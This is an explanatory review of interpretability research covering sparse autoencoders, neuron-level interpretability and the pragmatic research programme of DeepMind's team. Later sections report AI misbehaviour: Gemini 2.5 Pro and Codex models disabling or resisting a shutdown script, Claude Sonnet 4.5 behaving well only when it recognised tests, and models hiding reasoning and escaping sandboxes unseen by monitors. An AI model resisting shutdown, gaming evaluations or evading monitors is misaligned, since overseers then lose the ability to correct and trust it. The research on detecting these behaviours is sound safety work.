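| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data | Well below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
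| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on the activations | 0.048 lower |
| The same, with an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.002 lower than on the activations | 0.039 lower |

The team suspected its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had not trained them on the model's own conversations, so it fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats did about as well.

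The lower scores of the probes on reconstructions help explain the failure. These probes could use all the latents at once, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain their scores. The SAE had lost some information that the linear probe relied on, and the loss mattered much more on unfamiliar data.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One task could have been a poor match for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, ran a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and used SAEs from Gemma Scope and a similar collection for a Llama model. They also made the tasks harder by limiting the training data, unbalancing the two classes or corrupting some labels, since SAEs might help most in those conditions.

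The main comparison measured how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each task, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from the same five plus SAE probes. With plenty of clean data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. With corrupted labels or a shift to new kinds of data, a plain linear classifier beat SAE probes on average.

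In one failure with a clear cause, a latent that fired on the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting it in English sentences but 0.64 in French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent had learned something closer to an English expression than the general concept its description suggested.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about the misuse of biology. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

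### How much the negative results prove

SAEs could at best have tied with the linear probe on the harmful-intent test, because the probe scored 0.999. The researchers had also used SAEs to remove misleading cues from the data beforehand, which helped the probe too. Nanda answered that he would have been happy with a slightly lower score from the SAEs, but that a large gap meant they had failed to find the right concepts.

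The reason they failed is less clear. Smith and colleagues considered several explanations and guessed that more than one was true. The SAEs may have missed relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. They may also have represented misleading cues as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the meaningful ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so that even a perfect SAE would do badly. One commenter suggested that the model might represent a slightly different concept of harm, and that a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses.

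Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made the most substantial criticism. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage on new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. He therefore thought the negative result should count against interpretability more generally, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect it to help. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the experiment, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability overall.

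Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his argument does not explain the results on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would have kept the information those probes needed.

Marks preferred tests in which a person uses their understanding of the latents. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues stopped a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions. They switched off latents that looked gender-related, without using any data that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too, and he accepted that this made the result less impressive.

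Nanda told Marks that the harmful-intent test was only one of his reasons for cutting back on SAEs. They had also done badly at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at other kinds of probing, and researchers kept finding faults in the latents. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" already represents its first letter. Most of the successes seemed contrived, and he argued that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, good uses should have been easier to find.

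This is a reasonable case for putting less work into a resource-intensive method, and the 113-dataset study makes it considerably stronger. It is a weaker argument that SAEs cannot work, because nearly all the tests used concepts that researchers had already defined and labelled, which naturally favours supervised probes.

### What the team kept

Smith and colleagues gave research into improving SAEs a lower priority for the time being and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop, and they said they might return to the work if someone made progress on the main faults. They already found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging, because a small change to the loss appeared to reduce feature absorption.

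The team also reported one clear success. Among the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, it found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, since every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team doubted it would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience. One latent helped them discover that a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels, about 25% according to a vote among three language models. They later found that an ordinary linear classifier could reveal the same problem. But the latent was considerably more accurate than the classifier on the mislabelled sentences, even though both had learned from the faulty labels.

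In these cases the researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for, and Nanda came to see this kind of discovery as the main use of SAEs. This view also helps explain why the team released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after the cutback. The collection covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders, a related tool that predicts a layer's output from its input and so helps researchers trace computations between layers. The team had stopped treating better SAEs as a research priority, but still wanted people to have them for exploring models. Training accounts for most of the cost, so one shared set spares many groups that expense.

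### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Evidence from 2026 raises doubts about the usual measures of SAE quality. Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with exactly the right number of latents.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. So a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though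 how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random starting values. If high scores on the standard measures reflect real discoveries, these SAEs should score much lower than normal ones. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay fairly close to a random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted when latents fire, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. On a test of editing specific facts, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAE.

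This version still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but a direction at that limit can have a component of 0.6 along something entirely new. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAE could still pick out single concepts about as well as a normal one, but it was clearly worse at reconstruction and factual editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not claim that the method has failed.

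### Are individual neurons readable after all?

SAEs are worth using only if neurons are too hard to interpret directly, which several groups questioned in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents can.

The wider dispute began in October with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now argues that he and others misread it. In his account, a neuron's different uses usually develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" to anyone who hasn't watched the neuron develop.

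Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. Nanda objected that Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026).

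Goodfire followed with measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selectively used parts of a newer Qwen model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. That figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is often easy to rule out. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

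The result on sparsity may not carry over to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons on each token than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total, because it has many more neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction by a larger model means putting more of them together.

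Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found a different reason for optimism. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as *Fact Finding* had suggested, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

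*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, applied neurons to practical tasks. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also fallen short of such classifiers in March 2025.

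## What is pragmatic interpretability, and does the case for it hold?

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced its pragmatic approach to interpretability, which puts safety problems first. Seven months earlier, Nanda had publicly given up the popular argument that interpretability offers a reliable way to catch a deceptive AI.

### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Nanda used to think interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. He rejected this argument in May 2025 in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He still thought that tests of a model's outputs were deeply flawed, but he now thought that methods for reading its internals were just as flawed.

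The tools make errors, and researchers have no record of a model's true thoughts to check the results against. Showing that deception is absent is especially hard, because a search of the activations that finds no sign of it may have missed the relevant feature. These problems remain even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda also thought people can rarely be very confident about complex properties of complex systems in unpredictable situations.

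Nanda used "high reliability" to mean perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument did not depend on the exact figure. He doubted that any existing approach would meet that standard for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He made an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, which he did not feel able to predict.

Nanda wanted developers to combine imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Suppose one monitor reads a model's outputs, another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. So an unreliable method of reading a model's internals can be useful if its mistakes differ from those of other methods.

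Several other methods he suggested use the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A second model could read it for signs of bad intent, or researchers could edit it so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. Researchers could also question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies. For the first very powerful systems, Nanda thought monitoring the chain of thought would bring benefits more easily than interpretability.

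Nanda wrote the post partly in response to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would produce such a scan within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Nanda originally framed his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception, but he corrected this because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. Amodei planned to use the scan alongside other methods for training and aligning models, so the two disagree mainly about how reliable the scan could become.

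Amodei also wanted interpretability to provide evidence about deceptive AI. He argued that the debate over it is so polarised partly because nobody has caught a model being deceptive. Relatedly, a reader of Nanda's post said that finding a deceptive AI is a different goal from convincing other people you have found one. A tool that cannot show a model is honest might still provide good evidence that one is deceptive.

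Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Wiblin introduced the interview by citing Nanda's warning that interpretability's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

### How the programme works

Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues set out the new programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They gave two main reasons for changing course. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them, with persistent errors in SAEs and self-repair confusing the results of experiments. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The team's procedure would handle it as follows:

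1. Start with a way to make advanced AI safer. Developers want to check whether future models are aligned, and they cannot do so if a model behaves well only in tests.
2. Choose a North Star, the team's name for an intermediate goal that would help. Here, it is to stop models from acting differently in tests.
3. Choose a proxy task, which tracks progress towards the North Star and which researchers can measure on today's models. Here, they take a current model that acts differently in tests and try to suppress the difference.
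4. Check that interpretability researchers are well placed to help. The usual remedy would be more realistic tests, but these are hard to write, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote. Changing activations avoids this difficulty.
5. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering. Develop new methods only if these fail.
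6. Look for other explanations of the result, since an intervention may change behaviour through a side effect.

A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. The team thinks it would have learned much more from its 2024 SAE work if it had used such a task. Instead, it measured reconstruction error without knowing how low the error needed to be for an SAE to be useful.

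Some projects start from curiosity, without a proxy task. For these, the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests whatever turned up. It advises researchers who find none to stop, or to extend the limit only once. The team explored evaluation awareness in this way too. It read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, partly to see whether this training might cause models to recognise tests. It found some evaluation awareness, along with odd statements such as "My trust in reality is fading".

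A MATS project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin shows that a proxy task can come late in a project, as a test of a hypothesis. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and measured how much the two models' predictions for each next token differed. Few of the differences were large, and many of those came at the start of sentences where the reasoning model went back to check its work, often with the word "Wait". Given that word, the base model could continue fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at identifying when to do so. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

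Nanda's earlier list of 200 problems directed beginners towards toy models. The team now advises against exploring toy models or tiny language models without a convincing North Star and proxy task, because the quirks of such models may not carry over to advanced systems.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

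Lindsey's group made a steering vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The simplest such vector is the activation on a prompt that suggests a test minus the activation on one that does not. Subtracting the group's vector raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this method, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier.

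The 8% is a rough guide to how the model would behave outside tests. The steering only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because the vector might include concepts related to misalignment, and changing those could cause bad behaviour directly. The DeepMind team does not think this happened but considers it important to check. It also regards today's alignment tests as highly contrived. The evidence is firmer that the original 0% gave little assurance, because the model recognised the tests.

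The case supports simple methods more than the team's procedure. Lindsey's group began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not by choosing a proxy task. They found that the model then blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not increase blackmail. A group that aimed only to stop such remarks might have settled for one of those vectors.

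Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research. The DeepMind team agrees that this approach works for his group, which has good research judgement and early access to models that few others have studied. It expects that most researchers lack these advantages and need firmer limits.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not use activations. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The shutdown script was in the same environment, and the model sometimes disabled it. Models sometimes did this even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

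The researchers wanted to know whether this was real misalignment or had a harmless explanation. They read the chain of thought and saw that the model could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and that it sometimes prioritized the problems. When they added a statement to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in this setting, since a small change aimed at that cause removed it completely. It is weaker evidence about other models. Palisade, an AI safety research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not examine those models' internals, but speculated that models specialised for coding may tend to treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

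### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Concept ablation came from a MATS project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang that followed the team's procedure more closely. Training data can contain misleading cues that developers cannot realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. Casademunt and Juang chose a demanding proxy task in which every training example contains such a cue, and they tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data.

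They first tried several methods that failed, including one that removed unwanted concepts from the gradients used to update the model. The method that worked removes those concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. For a concept with a single direction u of length 1, this means replacing each activation x with

x − (x · u)u

The result has no component along u, so the model cannot use that direction to fit the training data. If a concept occupies several directions, the method removes them all.

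Casademunt and Juang used it to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes the model behave badly in many other situations. They needed to know where to find the unwanted concepts in the activations, but not how the model used them. The method is therefore limited to concepts that researchers have already identified as a problem.

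### Curiosity, breakthroughs and misleading tasks

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also worried that pragmatic projects could drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

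Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thought approaches such as chain-of-thought monitoring could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that they would work. Ngo accepted that incremental work might reduce risk, but thought this would require luck and that such work could easily do harm. Shah agreed that any project might backfire, but expected the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. Their disagreement was mostly about AI safety in general, so interpretability results alone are unlikely to settle it.

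The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They are advising the next researcher deciding what to work on, because they believe most of the field already favours curiosity-driven work. But they are unsure whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, which weakens the case for moving people away from it. Some pragmatic successes also build on older basic research. Steering, for example, relies on the idea that models represent concepts as directions, which Nanda helped test on Othello-GPT.

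Others also defended the older style of research. David Bau responded with *In Defense of Curiosity*, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after the team's announcement. The team wants ambitious work to show results on practical tasks too, but it had not called for such work to stop, and it would welcome a highly complex method that succeeded on those tasks. ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter network, described the following month, suggests that such results could take a long time.

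Proxy tasks can mislead researchers as well. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the North Star, test on different data, and replace the task if it stops being informative. This depends on someone noticing the problem, which is difficult when the real target is a future model.

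One commenter gave the example of a prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team had found this the best available way to extract secret knowledge. The commenter expected the attack to fail as models became more aware of such tricks, and suggested training today's models to know about it and then testing them. One author replied that an artificial model could be useful for testing a narrow prediction like this, but he much preferred natural behaviour in a real model when it was available.

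### The decline of visible reasoning

By the end of 2026, a method the team relied on had become less dependable. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reported that several properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

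The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide their reasoning in normal use.

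Nanda argued in May 2025 that a model working at the limit of its abilities would probably need to write down its intermediate steps. That may still be true, but models can now do much harder tasks without doing so. An investigation like the one into Gemini's shutdown behaviour would be harder if the model resolved the conflict without writing about it.

Watching only a model's actions is not an adequate substitute. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs in which it refused to try. Anthropic's safeguards were off during the tests. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed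 the most complicated actions. Phoenix reported that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

A day after AISI's report, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift much like DeepMind's in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team's main focus had been a long-term effort to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding these causes has become more important because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

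The announcement is evidence that a second leading team finds practical work more urgent, but the two teams did not reach this view independently. Lindsey's group had supplied DeepMind's main example, and he had commented on a draft of its programme. Lindsey also puts more weight on model internals than the DeepMind team did in 2025, when it stressed how much researchers could learn from the chain of thought. He cites Mythos 5.2's greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning as one reason to develop monitors that read activations directly. This fits the rule of trying simple methods first, which allows more complex methods when simple ones fail.

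One such method puts activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. As with SAEs, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. But the researchers also tested the method on practical tasks. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings.

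AI agents with this tool also did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed without seeing its training data. In an earlier, similar exercise, investigators had training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The newer result is better evidence that reading a model's internals can uncover a hidden problem.

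Individual neurons can be similarly useful. Shone and Dunlap used them to study methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
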